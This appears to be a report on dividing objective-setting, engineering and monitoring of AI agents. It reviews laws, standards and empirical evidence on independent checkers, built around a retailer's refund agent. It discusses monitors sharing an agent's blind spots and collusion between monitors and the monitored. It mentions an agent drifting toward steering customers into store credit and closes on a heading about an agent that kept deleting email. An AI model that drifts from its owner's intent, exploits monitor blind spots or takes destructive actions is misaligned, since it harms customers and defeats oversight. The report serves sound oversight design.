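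The retailer can also measure independence instead of inferring it from company names. Suppose it gives its monitoring tool 100 refund decisions in which an employee planted errors and 100 that the agent itself got wrong. If the tool misses 10 of the planted errors and 40 of the agent's own, ρ is 40% / 10% = 4. The tool may share the agent's blind spots, but the employee may also have planted errors that were too easy. To tell which explanation is right, the retailer should compare errors of the same kind and similar difficulty, such as fake photographs with fake photographs. It also has to repeat the measurement whenever either supplier changes its model, since two products that run on different models now may later run on the same one.

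## Which laws and standards require different people in these roles?

No major law or standard on AI requires an organisation to give the three roles to three different people. Some rules require only a named person to oversee the system, so the retailer could name its head of sales, who also sets the refund agent's objectives. Others require the overseer to be competent, and the head of sales could take a course. The retailer would have to choose someone else only if a rule required the overseer to be a different person from whoever sets the objectives, and few rules require that.

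### Competent overseers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI safety components in certain regulated products and systems used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Handling refunds isn't on the list. But suppose the retailer operates in Europe and buys a second agent to screen job applicants. The retailer's head of recruitment decides what that agent should look for.

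Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, in this case the retailer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

The word "authority" rules out someone like the student who reads fifty conversations a week and can only send an email, but not the head of recruitment. Paragraph 3, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", so the retailer may have her oversee the agent whose objectives she set, provided she has the training.

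The Act does require a second person in one situation, when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match from such a system, at least two competent people must each confirm it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. They may all work for the manager who wanted the system.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 26 also requires deployers to tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and to suspend use, if using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. This duty falls on the retailer as a whole, and the Act lets it choose who judges whether the risk exists. If the head of recruitment makes that judgment, she may wait too long, because suspending the system would set back her own hiring.

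The provider has even more freedom to check itself. For most of the uses in the annex, it assesses its own compliance before selling the system, without any outside body taking part.

None of these duties applies to the recruitment agent yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them by amending the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published on July 24 and took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in the annex, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

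### The ban on conflicted data protection officers

The clearest ban on merging roles is in an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data in the EU. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on the law and monitors whether it complies. Article 38(6) lets the officer have other duties, but the organisation must ensure that these don't create a conflict of interests.

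The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what counts as a conflict in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). An employee of X-FAB, a German chipmaker, chaired the works council, which represents staff to management, and was also the company's data protection officer. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer because it thought the two posts conflicted, and he sued.

The court held that a conflict of interest may exist if the officer's other duties include setting the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must decide this case by case, looking at how the company is organised. In June 2023, the German Federal Labour Court then ruled that the chair of a works council normally can't be the data protection officer, because the council decides which personal data it asks the employer for and how it uses them. The German court did not require proof that the employee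 had done either job badly.

The GDPR forbids employers to dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job. German law goes further by requiring a good reason for any dismissal, and the CJEU accepted that rule as long as it doesn't keep an officer in place who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. A retailer that wanted to protect its monitor from reprisal would need a similar exception.

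On April 28, 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined Proximus, the country's largest telecoms operator, €50,000 over such a conflict, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020). The company's data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and internal audit departments. AKD's *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines Proximus for DPO's conflicting functions* (2020) reports that the authority found a conflict in each of the three. The head of a department decides why and how it processes personal data, so the officer would have been checking his own decisions. According to the National Law Review, the authority also objected to the audit job because employees are supposed to be able to confide in a data protection officer, and they might not do so if the same person could decide to dismiss them.

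Auditors and compliance staff handle a lot of personal data themselves, and somebody else has to check how they do it. Proximus may have seen little harm in adding this role to the officer's three other jobs because they all involved checking other people's work too.

The ban applies to engineers as well as objective owners. Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes* lists chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of people who also serve as data protection officer and may now have a conflict of interest. At the retailer, the head of sales decides why the refund agent looks at a customer's past orders, and the engineer may decide which orders it sees, so neither of them should be the data protection officer.

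The officer would be only a partial monitor, however. The GDPR requires them to report to the highest level of management and forbids the retailer to tell them how to do the job, but they can only advise the retailer to stop the agent. They also have no reason to object when the agent steers customers towards store credit, unless it misuses the customers' data in the process.

### The Three Lines Model and the EU's Code of Practice

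The Three Lines Model divides a whole organisation this way, not just its handling of personal data. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version in 2020. As in Schuett's proposal for AI developers, the first line does the core work, the second supports and challenges it, and the third is internal audit.

The Institute of Internal Auditors requires only internal audit, the third line, to be independent of management. An organisation may blend the first two lines, but if the head of audit also takes on compliance work, somebody else has to assess that work. Proximus had put one person in charge of departments in both the second and third lines.

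At an AI developer, Schuett puts both the researchers who train a model and the staff who turn it into a product in the first line. Suppose they want to release a model. A risk team in the second line asks whether the tests covered what the model will do with access to a payment system. The auditors in the third line find out whether the risk team had enough time and information to object and whether anyone answered its objections, and report this to the board. They don't need to repeat the tests. Critics doubt that the lines work this well in practice.

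The model puts both the head of sales, who sets the agent's objectives, and the engineer, who builds it, in the first line, so it doesn't separate those two roles.

The EU has adopted a very similar scheme for developers of the most advanced AI models. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8, in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides the management of severe risks into four responsibilities. A company more or less automatically fulfils this part of the Code if it assigns them as follows.

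| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | Nearest part of the Three Lines Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run activities such as research or product development | First line |
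| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work, checking it and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities | Second line |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

Under the rule on support and monitoring, the executive in charge of this work "must not also be responsible" for business activities that may produce the risk. A head of research can own the risks of a new model but can't also be the executive who monitors how the company handles them.

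Anthropic has signed the Code, and under its 2025 policy its Responsible Scaling Officer was also its chief science officer. If that made him responsible for research, he couldn't be the monitoring executive under the standard arrangement. The overlap doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic may have given the monitoring job to another executive, or may argue that its structure suits a different division of roles, which the Code allows.

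The rule has weaknesses even when a company follows it exactly. The monitoring executive both conducts risk assessments and checks the company's process for them, so they partly check their own work. The chief executive is normally in charge of both the monitoring executive and the head of research. Commitment 8 also doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to halt a model.

The Code does address overseers who have the title but not the means to do the job. It requires companies to give people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. It also lists signs of a healthy culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

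Smaller companies face looser requirements. One board member can take on the oversight. An executive must still support and monitor the work, but may also run research or product development. The board can provide the assurance itself by periodically reviewing the company's processes.

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. It gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. The safety chapter's chairs expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so it is irrelevant to nearly every business that uses an agent.

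### Advice from NIST, bank regulators and Singapore

More organisations can use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which covers AI systems of any kind. NIST recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. At the retailer, an engineer who works on the website could assess the refund agent. That would help with the misread $200 limit, but she might report to the same manager as the agent's engineer and use the same AI model to write her tests.

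NIST also recommends that organisations make someone responsible for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use, but it doesn't require that person to be independent of whoever wants the system to run.

American bank regulators have addressed this question for longer, because banks use statistical models to predict, for instance, which borrowers will default. In 2011 they issued guidance that a model should generally be validated by people who had not developed it, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), people who challenge a model need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

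The new guidance is less strict about who the validators are. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the structure of the bank's risk management. There is a case for this, since Xiang and colleagues found that an outside reviewer less skilled than the author can make the work worse. But judging a review's rigour takes an examiner much more work than checking an organisation chart to see whether the validators answer to the developers.

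Banks may also ignore the guidance without criticism from their supervisors, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, which leaves each bank to work out its own controls for them. A bank with a refund agent would therefore get more specific advice about its credit-scoring formula than about the agent.

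Singapore has written guidance for agents in particular. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the first version in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Adopting it is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes an example of how a company might divide the work:

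- Leaders set high-level goals, decide what agents may be used for and limit which data they can reach.
- Product teams design and build the agents, test them before launch and monitor them afterwards.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly try to break the agents' defences.
- Users follow the company's policies and report problems.

Unlike the Three Lines Model, this separates the objective owner from the engineer. But the product team both builds and monitors the agent, so the team could repeat the $200 mistake in its tests and alarms.

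IMDA presents this as an illustration, and its example from the accounting firm PwC divides the work a little differently. PwC's Singapore office uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the purpose is legitimate and is accountable for responsible use, and a separate risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system also monitors it for model changes, but the specialists who use the drafts review every one first. A retailer can't review refund messages this way, because an employee would have to read several hundred a day.

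IMDA is stricter about how well overseers do their job. It suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how long they take over each decision, since a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds is probably not reading it. It also recommends tying each agent's digital identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent. The retailer could therefore list its sales department without naming a person.

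### Outside auditors in Illinois

Three American states now regulate the largest AI developers: California through SB 53, New York through the RAISE Act, and Illinois through SB 315, which its governor signed on July 7, 2026. The laws' main duties apply to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and, for whistleblowers, on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

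| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Company publishes its own safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
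| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws require the company to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. California and New York let the company decide how much those outsiders do. Illinois is the first state to require an independent auditor. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor also needs experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because ordinary auditors often lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

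The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, much of which requires the company to write a safety framework and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of the bill, requires the framework to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how it governs itself internally. A company whose framework gave release decisions to the head of research could follow it and pass the audit.

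The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out its duties. Latham & Watkins take this to mean that auditors will ask whether these people have enough authority and resources. If so, an auditor would have to report a safety chief who had no real authority. Unlike the EU's Code, the Act doesn't require the company to put that person outside research or product development.

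The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It keeps the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but no state body has an explicit right to see it (DLA Piper, 2026). If the company redacts the part about its safety chief, the public may not learn of the problem, and the attorney general may have to go to court to find out.

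Illinois gives staff a more direct way to get around a manager. It requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, to update the person who made the report every month and to send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. This could help a monitor with no power to halt anything, but quarterly summaries are slow when an agent is already misbehaving.

According to DLA Piper, independent audits are also under consideration elsewhere, including in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two federal legislators.

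### What none of them requires

The table below applies the same test to each text.

| Text | Named person? | Competent person? | Different person? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, the deployer must assign people | Yes | No, apart from the two people who confirm a biometric match | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| GDPR, Article 38(6) | Yes | Yes | Yes, the officer may not set the aims and means of processing | Law since 2018 |
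| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Yes | Yes, "suitable" executives for ownership | Yes, for the monitoring executive, except in smaller companies | Voluntary |
| Three Lines Model | Defines roles | Yes | Only for internal audit | Voluntary |
| NIST's framework | Recommends clear roles | Yes | Recommends assessors who were not front-line developers | Voluntary |
| US bank guidance | Yes | Yes | "Sufficient independence" | Not enforceable, and excludes agents |
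| Singapore's framework | A user, department or supervising agent | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Left to the company's framework | Left to the company's framework | No | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor assesses who is in charge | Yes, for the auditor | Yes, for the auditor | Law, with audits from 2028 |

None of these texts requires the objective owner and the engineer to be different people. Singapore's separates them, but only in an example, and the EU's Code allows the same executive to run research and be responsible for its risks. An engineer could add "keep it engaging" to a chatbot's instructions and still comply with every text in the table.

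These laws and standards also don't require the person who can halt a system to be independent of the people who want it to run. The data protection officer is independent but can't halt a system. The overseer under the AI Act must be able to halt the system but may also be the person who set its objectives. The commitments that California's attorney general obtained for OpenAI's safety committee come closer to requiring this independence, but they bind only OpenAI.

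The rules also define independence by jobs, money and control, not by whether two checkers make the same mistakes. Under the Code, outsiders are independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or in management. The Illinois test covers financial interests and conflicts of interest. An auditor who used a developer's own AI model to read that developer's safety documents could pass both tests and still miss the same problems as the model.

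Most of these rules don't apply to the refund agent. It isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the retailer is far too small to be a frontier developer. The retailer's head of sales could set the agent's objectives, monitor it and edit its instructions without breaking any of these rules, as long as she isn't also the data protection officer.

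## Does separating the roles reduce failures, and what does it cost?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether AI agents fail less often when different people set their objectives, monitor them and build them. If separating these jobs cut the share of agents that have a serious failure each year from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 agents in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agents' owners would also have to let the jobs be assigned at random. The evidence therefore comes from pollution audits, banking and software, all of which differ from the oversight of AI agents in some respects.

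### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most convincing evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

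In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year test of a different system, which they ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
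| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
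| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The old reports greatly understated pollution. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the dust and soot from a plant's boiler), when the true figure was 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

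False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Some misreporting continued, as auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the repeat measurements.

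About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, since the same plants had broken the rules before. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

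Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had some effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so the experiment had no comparison group for the bonuses alone.

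The experiment changed who chose and paid the plants' auditors, and whether anybody checked their work. It didn't test separation itself, because plants under the old system already had separate auditors, who worked for other companies and had their own qualifications. It is therefore weak evidence on whether the retailer should appoint a monitor for its refund agent, but strong evidence against letting the head of sales choose that monitor and write the monitor's annual review.

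Some of this carries over to AI better than the rest. Gujarat's auditors mostly knew, or could easily have found out, that their reports were false. New incentives can correct that kind of false reporting, but not a blind spot that the monitor and the engineer share. A second team can also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether a customer deserved cash. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to act on the reports, and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An honest monitor would probably change much less if nobody acted on its reports.

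The repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. If a student reads fifty of the retailer's conversations a week, someone from another department could reread ten of them, chosen at random, without seeing the student's verdicts. Rechecking verdicts would also make the missing study of AI agents much more practical, because researchers could measure false verdicts instead of waiting for disasters. They would need fewer than 40 independent verdicts in each group to detect an improvement as large as Gujarat's, where false verdicts fell from 29% to 5%.

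The result is relevant to the audits of AI developers that Illinois will require from 2028. Developers there will not be allowed to tie the auditor's payment to the audit's outcome, but they will still pay the auditor, who will presumably want to be hired again the next year. Gujarat reduced this pressure to please the client by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool. The state adopted the reforms in January 2015.

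### Risk officers in American banks

A large bank employs some people to make risky loans and trades, and others to challenge those decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised the second group, and combined it into an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives, so the index reflects the officer's standing as well as whether the bank had one.

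Banks with a high score in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer of the mortgage securities that later caused heavy losses. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extends the analysis to cover 1995 to 2010. Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk, the risk of very large losses, and during the crisis they also had fewer bad loans and better returns.

These are correlations, and a cautious board might both promote its risk officer and avoid mortgage securities. The officer would then look effective even if nobody listened to them. Ellul and Yerramilli partly allowed for this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which cancels out lasting differences in culture, and the result held. But a change in a bank's culture, for instance when a new chief executive arrives, could still cause both the officer's promotion and the bank's caution.

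Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee on the board did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, a committee can be valuable without making the bank safer. Banks make money by taking risks, and their shareholders may want better-chosen risks instead of fewer.

The two findings are compatible, since a bank can create a committee without giving anybody the standing to contradict a profitable trader. For the retailer, this suggests that appointing a monitor whom the head of sales has to take seriously would be better than adding a quarterly AI committee. The evidence for that is only suggestive. A bank's risk officer also has an easier task in one respect, because banks have long experience of measuring loan losses, while the retailer has little experience of measuring whether an agent still serves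 its purpose.

### Outside approval of software changes

The best-known evidence against separation comes from software. Many companies require a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve important changes before release. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals about such practices. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required this approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, judged on how quickly their teams delivered software and how reliably it worked. The researchers also tested whether more formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes, and found no evidence that it was.

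DORA's suggested explanation is that approval takes time, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches. Suppose the refund agent's engineer makes 20 changes a month, each with a 2% chance of containing a fault. If the engineer releases them one at a time, 2% of releases go wrong. If a board meets once a month and releases all 20 together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The engineer then has to search 20 changes for the cause instead of one.

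Part of any link between large batches and failed changes could come from how teams count changes, which weakens the evidence. In this example, about the same number of faults reach customers either way, but a team that counts each release as one change would report a failure rate of 33% instead of 2%.

DORA's survey also can't establish its claim that outside approval has "a negative impact". DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, troubled teams would have more approvals even if the approvals did no harm, and a real benefit could be hidden because the teams that adopted them were already failing more often.

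British financial firms had a similar experience. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed major technology changes from 2019 and found that change advisory boards had approved more than 90% of them. At some firms the board had never rejected a change, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). A board that approves everything may not be scrutinising changes properly, or its existence may discourage people from proposing bad ones. The FCA questioned how effective some of the boards were. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* reports that firms that released smaller changes more often tended to have fewer incidents. But the FCA also found that changes succeeded more often at firms with strong governance and risk management, so its review doesn't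 support abandoning control.

DORA doesn't either. It agrees that no individual should control a whole process. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, its current guidance, recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, and that automated tests catch faults early. The board would then help teams coordinate and settle large trade-offs, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch. DORA also suggests automatic limits, such as a cap on how much a change may add to computing costs, that apply even after a colleague has approved the change. The retailer's payment system works the same way when it rejects refunds above $200.

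AI has made the problem more pressing. Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams that use more AI still tend to have less stable software, which it attributes to faster work exposing weak testing and slow feedback. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend reviewing AI-written code a "verification tax" and warns that testing and change approval must expand to handle the extra volume. A weekly committee will struggle to read ten times as many changes, but companies also have more reason to check changes when AI wrote so many of them.

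DORA's findings apply well to approving changes to an agent's software but poorly to drift. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and somebody has to repair it. If the engineer's edit makes the refund agent offer store credit more often, the change counts as a success because the service keeps running and nobody repairs anything.

### The case for one team

In 2006 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summed up the alternative to separation as "you build it, you run it". Amazon's developers operated their own services instead of handing them to another department. Developers who have to get up at night when their software breaks learn the effects of their mistakes and have a strong reason to prevent more. They can also start a repair without first explaining the system to someone else, and they can't shift responsibility for the failure to another department.

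Giving a single team full authority is appealing because such a team could have restored the refund agent's old version within minutes on the weekend when refunds doubled. Nobody on duty that weekend had the authority to do it.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) offers some support. Low-performing teams were almost four times as likely as the best teams to outsource whole functions, such as testing or operations. But outsourcing testing also involves a contract, physical distance and often a wish to save money, so the figure is weak evidence about testers who work in the same room as the developers. Companies may also outsource more because they are already struggling.

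The argument for one team depends on failures hurting the people who caused them. An outage hurts the developer, who is woken to fix it. But when the agent steers customers towards store credit, the customers bear the loss, the team gets no alert, and its figures may even improve. So a single team works well for keeping the agent running, but it is poorly placed to notice when the agent has stopped serving its purpose.

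The two camps therefore disagree less than you'd expect from their slogans. The retailer could let the engineer's team build the agent, operate it and restore old versions, with a colleague reviewing each change. Somebody outside the team would judge whether the agent still treats customers as the objective owner intended. The colleague's review takes little effort and is well informed, but it isn't very independent.

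### When a second check is worth its cost

Honest checks usually cost more than the token checks they replace. Gujarat's auditors received nearly twice the old fee, and the old audits were cheap largely because many auditors had skipped the measurements. In software, delay is often a bigger problem than the expense, and it holds up repairs too.

The retailer can estimate whether a review of the engineer's changes is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a change is harmful, c the share of harmful changes the reviewer catches, and H the loss from a harmful change that gets through. A review pays for itself if

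q × c × H > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of the delay

Suppose one change in 50 is harmful, the reviewer catches 40% of those, and each one that gets through costs $20,000. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $160. If a colleague can do the review in an hour for $60, the retailer gains $100 on average. If the change has to wait a week for a committee, and each week without the change costs $500 in complaints and staff time, the retailer loses at least $340 on average.

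The answer depends on the stakes. A change that lets the agent close customers' accounts might have a one-in-five chance of being harmful, and a review would then prevent an average loss of $1,600, enough to justify even the delay of a committee review. DORA lists applying the same procedure to every change as a common mistake. Doing so wastes most of the reviewers' attention on changes that hardly need it.

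### Many hands, collusion and false comfort

Adding people can make each of them less careful. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result. The same could happen with the refund agent. The monitor sees more store credit in March and assumes the owner wanted it. The owner assumes the monitor would have raised any problem, and the engineer assumes both have seen the chart.

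Adding monitors can weaken protection if each one relaxes because others are watching. Suppose one person who knows that nobody else is watching would notice a problem 80% of the time, but each of three people sharing the job would notice it only 40% of the time. If the three miss problems independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The retailer would then be paying three people for slightly worse protection than one person provided, and the protection would be even worse if the three tended to miss the same problems.

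Thompson's answer was to hold individuals responsible for their own contributions, not just the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. For the agent, that means writing down who must act on each kind of alarm. Other people may still raise an alarm, but they have no duty to respond to it.

A monitor can also side with the people being monitored. In a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker wants hidden, and can hide it but not forge it. If a report would cost the worker $5,000, the worker will offer up to $5,000 for silence. The owner therefore has to make an honest report worth at least that much to the supervisor, which adds to the cost of supervision.

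Gujarat's repeat measurements work by making auditors more expensive to bribe. Suppose an auditor would lose future work worth 500,000 rupees if a false reading were exposed, and each reading has a 20% chance of being measured again. The auditor's expected loss from lying is then 100,000 rupees, so they should refuse any smaller bribe. Without second measurements, the minimum bribe falls close to zero. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform package depend on one another for this reason. Higher pay alone would leave room for bribes, and with checks alone, auditors who hoped a plant would hire them again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

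Collusion at the retailer doesn't require a bribe. The head of sales might give the monitor a generous annual review, or the monitor might like the engineer and not want to make a colleague work through the weekend. Rotating monitors weakens these ties, but it also loses what each monitor has learned. Schuett cites research that found audits of computer systems were better when the auditors were technically competent and had good relations with the people they audited. Some of the closeness that makes collusion possible also makes a monitor useful, so it is probably better to recheck a sample of the monitor's work than to keep the monitor distant from everyone.

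The third danger is that engineers may test the agent's work less because they know a monitor will check it. If the share of faulty changes rises from 2% to 4% as a result, and the monitor catches 40% of the faults, 2.4% of changes go out with a fault, up from 2% before the retailer hired a monitor.

Britain's Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after banks had rigged the Libor interest rate. In 2013 the Commission concluded that the three lines of defence, the earlier version of the auditors' Three Lines Model, had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. The Commission wanted banks to assign their most important responsibilities to named senior people, and British regulators introduced rules of this kind in 2016.

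Schuett (2022) lists other criticisms in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. One is that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Another, which he quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya, is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He still recommends the model to AI companies, but found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, an audit may make managers feel safer even if it does not reduce risk.

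The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation used it, but companies may adopt it because regulators and competitors expect them to. Scandals at banks that used the model don't show that it fails, since those banks may have applied it badly. Schuett thinks the lack of evidence may be partly because randomised trials of organisational structure aren't feasible. The Gujarat experiment is a partial counterexample, and a company with several hundred agents could run its own trial by randomly choosing which ones get an independent monitor.

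### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence favours some features of separation much more than others.

| Feature | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The people under review neither choose nor pay the checker | For: false reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat | The researchers tested it only as part of a package |
| Somebody rechecks a random sample of the checker's work | For: part of the same package | It works best where a second person can measure the same thing |
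| The checker earns more for accuracy | For: reported pollution jumped when Gujarat's bonuses began | No comparison group for the bonuses |
| The checker's findings have consequences | For: the plants that faced the harshest penalties cut pollution most | Inferred from the pattern of results |
| The checker has high standing | For: Ellul and Yerramilli's banks, and the Parliamentary Commission's findings | Correlation and testimony |
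| An outside board approves every important change | Against: DORA found slower delivery and no sign of fewer failures | A survey, in which troubled teams may have added approvals |

An organisation chart shows almost none of the features that the evidence supports. Gujarat's old system completely separated the auditor from the plant on paper, yet it produced thousands of false readings. A retailer that moves its monitor into another department but leaves the head of sales in charge of the monitor's pay would repeat that arrangement.

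All of this evidence concerns the monitor or the person who approves a change. None of the studies tested whether a system does better when one person sets its objectives and another builds it. The case for that separation rests on incidents such as the edits to Grok's prompt, and on the argument that engineers have no special authority to decide what a company owes its customers. Both are reasons to record who decided what, but neither is evidence of how many failures the retailer would avoid by appointing a separate objective owner.

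## How can an organisation assign the roles when it has few people?

When an agent belongs to one person, that person usually holds all three roles. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was in this position in February 2026 when she gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her personal email. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone.

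### The agent that kept deleting

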